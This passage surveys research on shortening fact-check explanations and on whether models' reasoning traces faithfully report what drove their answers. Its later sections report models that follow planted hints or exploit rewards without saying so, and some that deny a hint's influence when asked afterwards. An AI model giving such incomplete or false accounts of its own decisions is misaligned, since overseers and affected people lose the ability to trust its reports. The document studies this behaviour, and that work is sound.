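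Clarke and Lapata (2008), in *Global Inference for Sentence Compression*, added rules that apply to the sentence as a whole. They used integer linear programming, a method for finding the highest-scoring set of whole numbers that satisfies a list of linear constraints. Each word has a variable δ, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. For the phrase "who don't have fathers", the rule on negation is

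> δ(have) − δ(not) = 0

so "have" and "not" must stay or go together. Without the rule, a system could produce "who do have fathers", which is perfectly grammatical. Other rules keep a verb together with its subject and object, and prevent an adjective from staying without its noun. They sometimes block a good compression. For example, "this is not appropriate behavior" cannot become "this is not appropriate".

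The rules leave gaps that would matter in an explanation. The negation rule covers only the word "not", so it doesn't protect "never" or "without". A word such as "although" or "because" must stay if any other word in its clause stays, but the system may delete the whole clause, so it could remove the insurer's exception without breaking a rule. Another rule deletes everything in brackets, where a policy's drafter might well put an exclusion.

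Clarke and Lapata tested the rules with three scoring methods, and the rules improved all three. They measured how closely the grammatical relations in each output, such as subject and object, matched those in a compression written by a person. On newspaper sentences, this score rose from 36.0 to 40.8 out of 100 for the method that had done best without rules. It rose from 23.3 to 40.5 for another method, which gave extra weight to important nouns and verbs, especially those in deeply nested clauses. In a sentence reporting that a Mr Field "has said he will resign if he is not reselected", this weighting favours keeping the condition, without which he would seem to be announcing his resignation rather than threatening it. But it gives less weight to "has said", so the system can more easily drop the attribution.

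When two people compressed the same newspaper sentences, their versions scored only 65.8 against each other. People also delete words that matter. One person shortened "some control over the future growth of second homes" to "control over the growth of homes", which changes a limited power over people's additional homes into control over housing in general. The annotators had instructions to preserve the most important information, and the person who made this cut presumably thought they had done so. A system trained on such examples will learn to make the same cuts.

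### Learning which phrases to delete

By 2015, Katja Filippova and colleagues had trained a neural network to compress sentences by deleting words. Such a network can learn from examples which words to drop, without hand-written grammar rules. But the older method, integer programming, lets a user require that the result contain certain words and stay under a certain length, as *Query-focused Sentence Compression in Linear Time* (2019) describes. A network that only labels each word as kept or deleted can't guarantee either.

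The system in *Neural Extractive Text Summarization with Syntactic Compression* (Xu and Durrett, 2019) selects sentences from a news story and uses grammatical rules to list the phrases it could remove, such as adjectives, relative clauses and text in brackets. A neural network then selects which phrases to delete. To train it, Xu and Durrett removed each phrase in turn and compared the sentence with a summary written by a person. If the ROUGE score, which measures shared wording, went up, they labelled the phrase for deletion. In a story about artists and their cats, removing "well-known" raised the score from 19.4 to 20.4, while removing a phrase about "their furry friends" lowered it to 18.1.

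This test rewards the removal of any word missing from the human summary. A journalist might leave out "former" before "president" because readers already know who holds the office, and the network would then learn that the word can be dropped.

The researchers compared 40 of the system's summaries with the original sentences by hand and found 19 bad deletions. Eight came from mistakes in the grammatical analysis, such as the loss of "national" from "a UK national from London". Another eight removed adjectives that the text needed to be correct, including "former" in "former president" and "nuclear" in "nuclear weapon". The remaining three included the loss of "first" and "second" from "students first, athletes second". An automatic grammar checker found 31 errors in 500 of the system's sentences, compared with 22 in 500 uncompressed ones, so the compressed sentences were still mostly grammatical.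 However, the checker would not flag a change from "former president" to "president", because both are grammatical.

### Editing an explanation phrase by phrase

Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, applied editing directly to explanations. They started with five or six sentences from a fact-checker's report, chosen by a version of Atanasova and colleagues' joint model. Their program then made up to 220 small edits, without being trained on examples of good editing.

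At each step, the program picks an operation and a phrase at random. It may delete the phrase, move it, or insert a word in front of it. A language model called RoBERTa proposes the word to insert, and another, GPT-2, picks the most fluent position for a phrase that moves. The program then scores the edited text:

> score = fluency¹·⁵ × worst keyword × overall meaning¹·² × shortness¹·⁴ × names⁰·⁹⁵

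Fluency is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the text. Overall meaning is the similarity between numerical representations of the edited text and the original sentences. Shortness is inversely proportional to the number of words, and the last term counts named entities, such as people and organisations. The program multiplies the terms, so a very low value for any one lowers the whole score.

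The keyword term works differently from an average. A standard program called RAKE extracts keywords from the original sentences. For each one, the editing program finds the most similar word in the edited text, and the term takes the value for the keyword with the poorest match:

> worst keyword = minimum over keywords k of ( maximum over edited words w of similarity(k, w) )

If three keywords have best matches of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40, the term is 0.40, although their average is 0.76. This is a good design for explanations because a text can keep most of its keywords and still lose the decisive one. However, RAKE ignores very common words, so "not" and "unless" are unlikely to become keywords.

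The program accepts an edit if

> new score ÷ old score > r

where r is 0.94 for moving a phrase, 0.97 for deleting one and 1.10 for inserting a word. An insertion must therefore raise the score by more than 10 per cent, while the program can accept a deletion that lowers it by almost 3 per cent. Deletion has a further advantage. Removing five words from a text of 100 raises the shortness term by about 7 per cent, so the other terms together could fall by nearly 10 per cent without blocking the edit. The fluency term will usually rise as well, because GPT-2 multiplies together one probability for each word.

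The program rejects any version with fewer than 40 tokens to keep the text from becoming too short. This is a loose limit, since the political explanations averaged 136 tokens before editing and 119 afterwards. It also doesn't control which tokens are kept.

When the search ends, another program corrects the grammar and removes sentences without verbs. Pegasus, a summarising model, then paraphrases the result, which reduces the average length for political claims to 99 tokens. This last stage does not use the scoring formula, so a paraphrase that changes the meaning reaches the reader unchecked.

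The final texts were easier to read. On the Flesch scale, where 100 is easiest, explanations of political claims went from 58.8 to 66.3 and explanations of health claims from 48.6 to 61.4. The scale depends on the length of words and sentences, so cutting a qualification can improve a text's score. Overlap with the journalists' justifications, measured by ROUGE-2, fell from 12.4 to 11.3 for political claims and from 12.4 to 9.6 for health claims.

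Two annotators for each collection compared 40 pairs of explanations, each pair consisting of the selected sentences and their edited version. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each annotator preferred one or the other. In the remaining pairs, the annotator had no preference.

| Criterion | Annotator | Political: selected | Political: edited | Health: selected | Health: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
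| Covers the important points | 1 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 |
| | 2 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Avoids repetition and irrelevance | 1 | 10.0 | 87.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| | 2 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 75.0 |
| Fluent | 1 | 40.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 52.5 |
| | 2 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 72.5 |

The editing was fairly successful on health claims. On political claims, both annotators thought the text had lost important information, and they disagreed about whether it had become more fluent.

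In a separate exercise, annotators tried to judge from an explanation alone whether the claim was true. Across both collections, they were right in 67 of 120 attempts with the selected sentences and 60 of 120 with the edited versions. For political claims, they said they had too little information in 10 of 60 attempts before editing and 16 afterwards. These differences could be due to chance, but they give little support to the paper's conclusion that editing preserves the information needed for the fact-check.

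### What happened to the face masks

Jolly and colleagues illustrate their method with a 2020 claim that the European Union had suspended delivery of 10 million face masks because of poor quality. According to the selected sentences, a first batch of 1.5 million masks had gone to 17 member states and Britain, and 600,000 of them lacked European certificates. Distribution was planned in weekly instalments over six weeks. A spokesman for the European Commission, Stefan De Keersmaecker, announced a decision "to suspend future deliveries of these masks".

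The edited explanation helpfully moves a sentence of background to the beginning and fixes an awkward phrase about medical standards. But it omits the delivery schedule, and in the last sentence the Commission has decided "to stop future deliveries". A suspension is temporary, but a reader could easily take "stop" to mean that the deliveries had ended for good.

The schedule is more important than it seems, because no other sentence lets a reader check the claim of 10 million masks. If every batch had been as large as the first, six batches would have come to 9 million, which is close to that number.

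The schedule was deleted during the search, so several scores could have caught it. The keyword term would fall if RAKE had picked out "weekly installments" and nothing similar remained. The names term would also fall if the entity tagger counted "six weeks" as a date. Overall meaning would probably change little, since the sentence was a minor part of the passage. The deletion would improve the score for shortness and probably the one for fluency. The program accepted the deletion, so any drop in the protective terms was too small to block it. A rule that rejected any edit with a keyword match below a fixed level might have worked better, because a gain in shortness couldn't then make up for a lost fact.

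The scores used in the search couldn't have revealed the change from "suspend" to "stop", because Pegasus made it after the search. Scoring the paraphrase probably wouldn't have helped much either, since the two words are similar in meaning and length, and "stop" might even have scored higher on fluency because it is more common. Catching the error requires checking whether the new sentence follows from the old one.

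The scores also don't measure whether an explanation agrees with the verdict. The paper lists the claim about the masks as false, yet both versions of the explanation largely support it. The program can't detect this mismatch because it compares each edited text with the selected sentences, not with the claim or its label.

The same paper includes a more serious case. An article had suggested that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have to stop calling COVID-19 an epidemic because the death rate had fallen so low. The selected sentences included a CDC statement that deaths had decreased but "remained at the epidemic threshold", and were likely to rise. The search cut this to a fragment ending in "deaths decreased, but". Pegasus then turned the fragment into a complete sentence saying that an article had reported a decrease in deaths "but that's what the latest CDC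 statement says". The search had removed the plainest reason to reject the claim, and readers no longer had a broken sentence to show them that something was missing.

The search also shortened "death rates alone do not define an epidemic" by deleting "alone". Jolly and colleagues regard the shortened sentence as equivalent to the journalist's, which also refers to death rates "alone". But the original allows death rates to be one criterion among several, while the shortened version seems to rule them out.

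Moving a phrase can also distort the meaning. Another explanation concerned a rumour that a group of men had fired on hikers in California. According to the source, there was no evidence that any of the men detained by police had committed a crime. The search deleted the words about their detention and moved "campers and hikers" into the sentence. Pegasus then rewrote the sentence to say there was no evidence of a crime "by any of the campers or hikers", so the explanation cleared the supposed victims instead of the suspects.

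### Rewriting after selection

Other systems select sentences and then generate a new text from them. Kotonya and Toni (2020) chose this approach in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* because explanations of health claims often contain technical language that rewriting could simplify. They collected 11,832 claims with texts by journalists in a dataset, PubHealth. Their system ranks an article's sentences by similarity to the claim and gives them to a summarising model trained on the journalists' explanations.

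About a third of the claims are headlines from the news agencies AP and Reuters, which the researchers assumed to be true. The "explanation" for each headline is a summary of the news story. One summary reports that a man told US lawmakers how tainted heparin, a blood-thinning drug, had killed his wife and son. It repeats the news without giving a reason to believe it. A model trained on this data therefore learns to retell news as well as to explain.

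Some of the generated explanations were hard to understand. One false claim was that the US health reform known as Obamacare required patients aged 76 and over to be admitted to hospital by their primary care doctor, or Medicare, the public insurance for older people, would not pay. The journalist's explanation said there was no such requirement. The explanation from the model trained on health claims included the sentence "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage", which means nothing in this context. A model trained on other topics wrote more clearly but put a correct statement under the heading "What's false", apparently copying the layout of a fact-checking website. The health model still had the higher average ROUGE-1 score (32.3 against 31.4).

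Five annotators checked 25 explanations of each kind for sentences that contradicted one another. They found no contradictions in 59 per cent of the health model's explanations and 66 per cent of the journalists'. This small difference is not very informative, because the annotators often disagreed with each other and journalists are unlikely to have contradicted themselves in a third of such short explanations.

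Kotonya and Toni trained the model that writes explanations separately from the one that predicts the verdict. Eldifrawi and colleagues note that this can make the explanation conflict with the verdict, and that some newer systems avoid this by giving the verdict to the text generator. The two then agree, but when the verdict is wrong, their agreement is a poor guide to quality because the generator produces an explanation that supports the mistake.

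Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, compared rewriting text with copying sentences from it. They used 6,451 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 1,838 from the British site Full Fact, and scored the outputs against the fact-checkers' own conclusions. Copying the sentences most similar to the claim gave ROUGE-1 scores of 0.39 for PolitiFact and 0.30 for Full Fact. Summarisation models with no training on fact-checks usually scored lower. After training on the fact-checkers' conclusions, with the claim included in the input, the best models reached 0.48 and 0.36.

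An example about vaccines shows how rewriting can add a caveat that copied sentences lack. The claim was that COVID-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. The two copied sentences repeated the claim and added that the medicines regulator had recorded just over 1,470 deaths following vaccination, which a reader could take as confirmation. The rewritten version explained, as the fact-checkers had, that a death reported after a vaccination is "no proof the vaccine was the cause". The rewriting model's input could include far more of the article than the two copied sentences, so the caveat may have come from there. However, the rewritten version began with "This is technically correct", which concedes too much because the claim was that vaccination had caused the deaths, not just that they followed it.

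Rewriting also made it possible for the model to generate an incorrect verdict. Russo and colleagues report that their models occasionally wrote "we rate this statement as false" about a true statement, because the phrase was so common in the PolitiFact training data. PolitiFact's conclusions usually restate the claim and end with a rating, so a model that learns this formula can match much of their wording. Part of the improvement in ROUGE may therefore come from the same formula that led to the incorrect ratings. A system that only copied sentences could still have chosen a misleading one, but it could not have produced a rating that wasn't in the article.

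### Deleting what the record does not support

Deletion can also remove invented details from a summary. Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) built an editor called CompEdit for this purpose in *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*. A program marks every name, date or number in a summary that doesn't appear in the source, and CompEdit rewrites the sentence without the marked items.

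To train CompEdit, the researchers needed pairs of good and bad summaries. They first trained another model to expand short sentences by adding first names and other details, much like the expansion described by the second half of Knight and Marcu's formula. They used this model to insert out-of-place details into good summaries, then trained CompEdit to recover the originals.

In one example, a summary included the claim that oil prices had "languished at $28 a barrel", a figure missing from the source. An editor that replaces wrong names and numbers with ones from the source made no change. A rewriting editor substituted $37.60, a price from the source, and added that prices were down 35 per cent over the year. A rule-based deletion program left the broken phrase "languished at a for much of the year". CompEdit produced a clean sentence in which markets closed lower as oil prices languished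 for much of the year, but it also dropped the fact that this was the last trading day of 2015, so a reader cannot tell when the markets fell.

On a set of BBC news summaries, CompEdit raised the share of names and similar items that also appeared in the source from 61.6 to 80.0 per cent. The fixed deletion rules reached 98.7 per cent but produced noticeably worse grammar. Running a rewriting editor before CompEdit gave 85.1 per cent. On another set of 503 summaries, people found that this combination reduced the number with factual errors from 62 to 30. Most of this improvement came from the rewriting editor, because CompEdit acted on only 2.5 per cent of the edited summaries.

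The method catches a limited kind of error. If a summary of the insurance file mentioned a late report in 2019 and the file did not, CompEdit could remove that detail. Nothing in "She reported the damage too late" would trigger an edit, because the sentence contains no name or number that is absent from the file. CompEdit also could not restore the missing hospital stay. Fabbri and colleagues warn that their editors don't remove every inconsistency.

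### Shortening with large language models

A large language model can select, compress and rewrite text in a single pass. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) describes a system that, unlike the systems of Kotonya and Toni and of Atanasova and colleagues, writes explanations without learning from human examples. The paper also notes that an earlier attempt with GPT-2 did worse on PolitiFact's reports than a method that copied sentences.

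Current models seldom write anything as clumsy as the Medicare explanation. This makes the text more pleasant to read, but it also makes errors harder to notice, because a fluent sentence with a missing condition does not alert readers the way a garbled one does.

After a single pass by a language model, a developer may also have only the record and the final text to compare. In the CDC example, the developer can compare the successive versions and find the edit that removed the epidemic threshold. A prompt like *MEMENTO*'s probably helps, but the model's output can still violate it, whereas integer programming can't return a sentence that breaks one of Clarke and Lapata's constraints.

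Keeping selection as a separate step would recover some of this control. If a model first copies out four sentences and then rewrites them, a person or a program can check the explanation against those sentences in a minute or two, far less time than it would take to check it against a 50-page transcript. This check can reveal the kind of damage that Pegasus did, but not a fact that the selection missed.

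### Small words that change the meaning

Many of the harmful edits affected only a word or two. These words fall into a few kinds, and a checker can look for each kind. The examples for negation, quantity and restriction come from Clarke and Lapata and from Xu and Durrett, and the other examples are invented.

| Kind | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | youth who don't have fathers | youth who do have fathers | The meaning is reversed |
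| Condition | Report within seven days unless in hospital | Report within seven days | An exception disappears |
| Hedge | The photographs may show older damage | The photographs show older damage | A possibility becomes a fact |
| Quantity | some control | control | A limited power seems complete |
| Attribution | A neighbour said that she left the tap running | She left the tap running | An allegation becomes a finding |
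| Restriction | former president | president | The phrase refers to a different person |

Removing a hedge, a condition or an attribution generally makes a statement stronger, so these errors don't cancel out over a long text. An explanation that loses many such words will sound more certain than the record it is based on. Large language models can have the same effect when they turn a finding about a scientific study's participants into a general claim.

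A list of protected words would help, but it can't cover every case, because the effect of a deletion depends on the rest of the sentence. "She bought a red car" can safely become "She bought a car", because the shorter sentence follows from the longer one. Deleting "red" from "Nobody bought a red car" gives "Nobody bought a car", which doesn't follow from the original.

Checking whether each statement in an explanation follows from the source is a better test than similarity of wording. "The policy requires a report within seven days" does not follow from a rule with an exception, and a permanent stop does not follow from a suspension. But the test applies only to statements that are in the explanation, so it does not detect omissions. "She reported the damage nine days after she noticed it" follows from the insurance file and passes, even if the explanation leaves out that she spent six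 of those days in hospital.

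## Putting a model's internal computation into words

A language model that reads an insurance file and refuses the claim computes with numbers rather than sentences. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers representing the model's internal state at that point. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation, or about 131,000 numbers per token. When it writes, it picks one token at a time from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so each choice carries at most 17 bits of information. This comparison exaggerates how much information the text loses, because many of the numbers overlap in what they represent, but no readable text could hold them all.

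A written explanation also has to name factors one after another and stop at some point, even though the late report, the postcode and the tone of the claimant's letter may all push the model towards refusal at the same time. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) call this lossy compression in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. Every account of a model's computation, including the model's own reasoning trace, therefore leaves something out, and in practice it is hard to tell whether a material fact is missing.

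Many researchers treat the trace as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper, found that about a quarter of the papers it reviewed on chain-of-thought prompting presented it as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI, at 16 of 42.

### Planting a hint

Researchers seldom know which facts influenced a model's answer, so they plant one. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint:

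> faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

Much of the current debate starts from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. They gave two models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hints that changed their answers. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of room does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, led a model to exploit hints for a higher score, its traces mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

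Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its score well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that his definition of acknowledgement was broader.

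Young's data show that the definition makes a big difference. He scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program looked for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the traces without them.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
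|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags mark this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, presumably because many traces named the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts such a trace as a full acknowledgement, but a stricter judge will often reject it because it reads as if the model noted the professor's opinion and then worked out the answer independently.

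Studies disagree about which hints models conceal. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged leaked answers only 1 to 3 per cent of the time and a person's opinion 17 to 47 per cent of the time, whereas Young's models acknowledged leaked answers more than any other hint. Young's version told the model to use the leaked information, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence for a difference between types of model is better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described a hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39, 59 and 75 per cent in three studies, so none of these figures should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

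### Models that mention the hint only when asked

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, would mention a hint they had been given. Given ordinary instructions to think step by step, they mentioned it in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 57.1 per cent for a Qwen model with only a few trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no real difference (21.8 per cent). But when Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4 per cent of the time.

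The evidence does not establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The follow-up came in the same conversation, so a model could have found the hint only then, by rereading the original question. Mehta also acknowledges that asking about hints may prompt a model to say yes.

The 20.7 per cent is not comparable with the other studies' rates either, because it covers all hinted questions, including those where the hint had no effect. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and explained why without mentioning the tag. This counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint, although the explanation left out nothing that had determined the answer. The program also searched the models' responses, and Young found that they mention hints far less often in their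 final answers than in their reasoning traces.

The more worrying cases are the 382 across the main experiment in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it. Mehta's breakdown lists 65 in which the model admitted the hint afterwards and 317 in which it denied it. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4 per cent figure, which allows for only a dozen denials under ordinary instructions and about 20 more under monitoring. The follow-up also included a question about whether the hints had influenced the model, so perhaps in most of the 317 cases it admitted seeing the hint but denied being swayed by it. If so, the model would usually have given a false account of its decision when asked afterwards.

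A direct instruction to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 per cent in the main experiment and 85 to 90 per cent in a later one. In another experiment, the instruction also lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent, and the models followed the misleading hints 53.2 per cent of the time instead of 29.5. When the questions contained no hints, the program still recorded a report of one in 68.2 per cent of trials. Some of these were probably not false reports, because the program counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", even "I see no hints in this question". Mehta did not check the program's results by hand.

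### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. In the insurance case, a hint test for the postcode would mark a trace as unfaithful if it named only the late report, even if the late report did affect the decision. They also warn that training models to pass these tests may teach them to mention planted hints without improving how they explain their real decisions.

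They first reproduced the usual result. With three small open models and three kinds of hint, at least 80 per cent of the traces behind switched answers did not acknowledge the hint. They then ran other tests on these traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for 58 of 95 traces with one combination of model, hint and question set, but for none of the 83 with another. In a second test, they retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting a single step changed the answer for at least half of the traces they could test.

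These tests show that a trace affected the decision, but not that it explains the decision accurately. Suppose the postcode leads the insurer's model to write a harsh argument about the late report, and that argument then determines the decision. Deleting the argument would change the outcome, so the trace would pass the test, but the policyholder would still not know that the postcode played a part.

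### Asking sixteen times

If a model omits the hint only because a short text can't include everything, it might mention the hint in another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 traces for each question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces acknowledges the hint:

> faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of sampled traces whose answer switched to the hinted one, and c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen traces all omit the hint. If 13 of 100 such traces acknowledged the hint, faithful@1 would be 13 per cent and faithful@16 would be 91 per cent.

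The results differed sharply between hints. With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, acknowledged the hint in at least one of 16 samples about 90 per cent of the time. The two small Llama models stayed below 50 per cent. With hints in metadata tags, or black squares marking the suggested option, taking more samples barely raised the rate for any of the three models. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, more samples raised the rate with all three hints, most of all with the professor's.

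Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curve as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as closer to real unfaithfulness. They argue that if models acknowledged hints at random, the curves would rise similarly for every hint. But that depends on how far apart the starting rates are. In their single-trace test, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in about 18 per cent of switched answers and the metadata hint in about 0.5 per cent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 16 attempts would raise the first rate to 96 per cent and the second to 8 per cent. Repetition alone could therefore produce one steep curve and one that looks almost flat.

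Scoring errors may also have steepened the professor's curve. A language model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and the researchers compared its judgements with their own on 100 traces. Only 36 per cent of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it wrongly marked about 11 per cent of the traces that didn't. If it made independent errors at that rate, a set of 16 traces with no acknowledgement would contain at least one false positive about 85 per cent of the time. The flat curves show that it can't have made so many errors with every hint. Zaman and Srivastava regard false positives as a minor concern because their other tests use only the traces marked as omitting the hint. But faithful@k depends on the traces marked as acknowledging it, so that reasoning doesn't apply there.

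### Does the trace carry the hint's influence?

A trace might omit the hint because the model had already reached the hinted answer and wrote an argument for it afterwards. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. They combined questions and traces from different runs and measured the probability the model assigned to the hinted answer. The probabilities below are invented.

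| Question given to the model | Trace given to the model | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 0.45 |

The direct effect is the increase from adding the hint to the question while keeping the old trace, here 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The indirect effect is the increase from swapping in the new trace while keeping the hint out of the question, here 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. An indirect effect of zero would mean that the new trace did not influence the answer.

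With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which gives the model the answer, while the indirect effect was larger with the black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the traces written with this hint made the hinted answer less likely.

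This is good evidence that traces can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it, and that such traces can mislead readers. In one example, the hinted model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles. This distorted argument helped produce the answer, but a reader would see only a strange mistake, with no sign that a hint had caused it.

A model that omits the professor in one trace can often mention the professor in another, so a developer who generates 16 traces may learn of an influence that would have been missing from a single trace. For the metadata hint, the extra traces mostly don't help. Zaman and Srivastava varied the number of traces but left their length to the model, so the experiment did not test whether longer traces would help. The result is also little help to a reader who receives only one trace. Most readers would want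 to know about a hint that changed the answer, whether its omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

### From activation to text and back

Researchers can also describe the activations directly, without relying on what the model writes. Nobody has a correct description to compare theirs with, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) turns the description back into numbers.

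Their method uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the model under study, which supplies an activation from one layer at one token. The second, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

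> L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. To put the error on a more useful scale, the researchers compare it with the error from guessing the average activation h̄ every time:

> variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

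If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is a perfect copy.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train it on summaries. They cut off passages of text at random points, take the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need at that point to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This initial training brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also builds in Claude's guesses about what a model attends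 to, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor copy the activation more closely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. By the end, the fraction of variance explained is between 0.6 and 0.8.

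The remaining 20 to 40 per cent measures only the size of what the text lost. A feature that accounts for very little of the activation's variance might still decide whether the insurer's model refuses a claim, and a description could omit that feature and still score highly.

The training formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, like the explainer and layperson in Treviso and Martins's experiment. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check the finished system for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change worsened the reconstruction only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Condensing a description to two or three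 sentences worsened the reconstruction substantially.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A description might match the activation without capturing anything the model uses. To test this, the researchers edited a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally writes a second line comparing the man's hunger to that of "a starving rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written the second.

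The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and they added the difference between these activations to the model's own activation at that point. The model then ended the couplet with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

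Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers as the right answer. This is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer, although the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

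### Convincing details that aren't there

The same descriptions contain confabulations. In the rabbit example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names, quotations and other specific details. Most of the false statements were at least related to the subject.

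The variance explained roughly doubled between the warm start and the end of training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same. Both could happen because the score applies to the description as a whole, so a false sentence doesn't lower it if the sentence has no effect on the reconstruction. A false sentence can even raise the score. Suppose the verbaliser describes the insurance file as "a late claim for a flooded kitchen in Leeds", although the file names no town. "Leeds" might lead the reconstructor towards British household insurance and so towards a better copy of the activation, in which case the reward would favour the false detail.

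The researchers tested this by deleting one statement at a time and measuring the change in error. Deleting true statements increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant statements increased it more than deleting irrelevant ones. The results were too noisy to separate true statements from false ones in any single description. Repetition was a somewhat better guide, because statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

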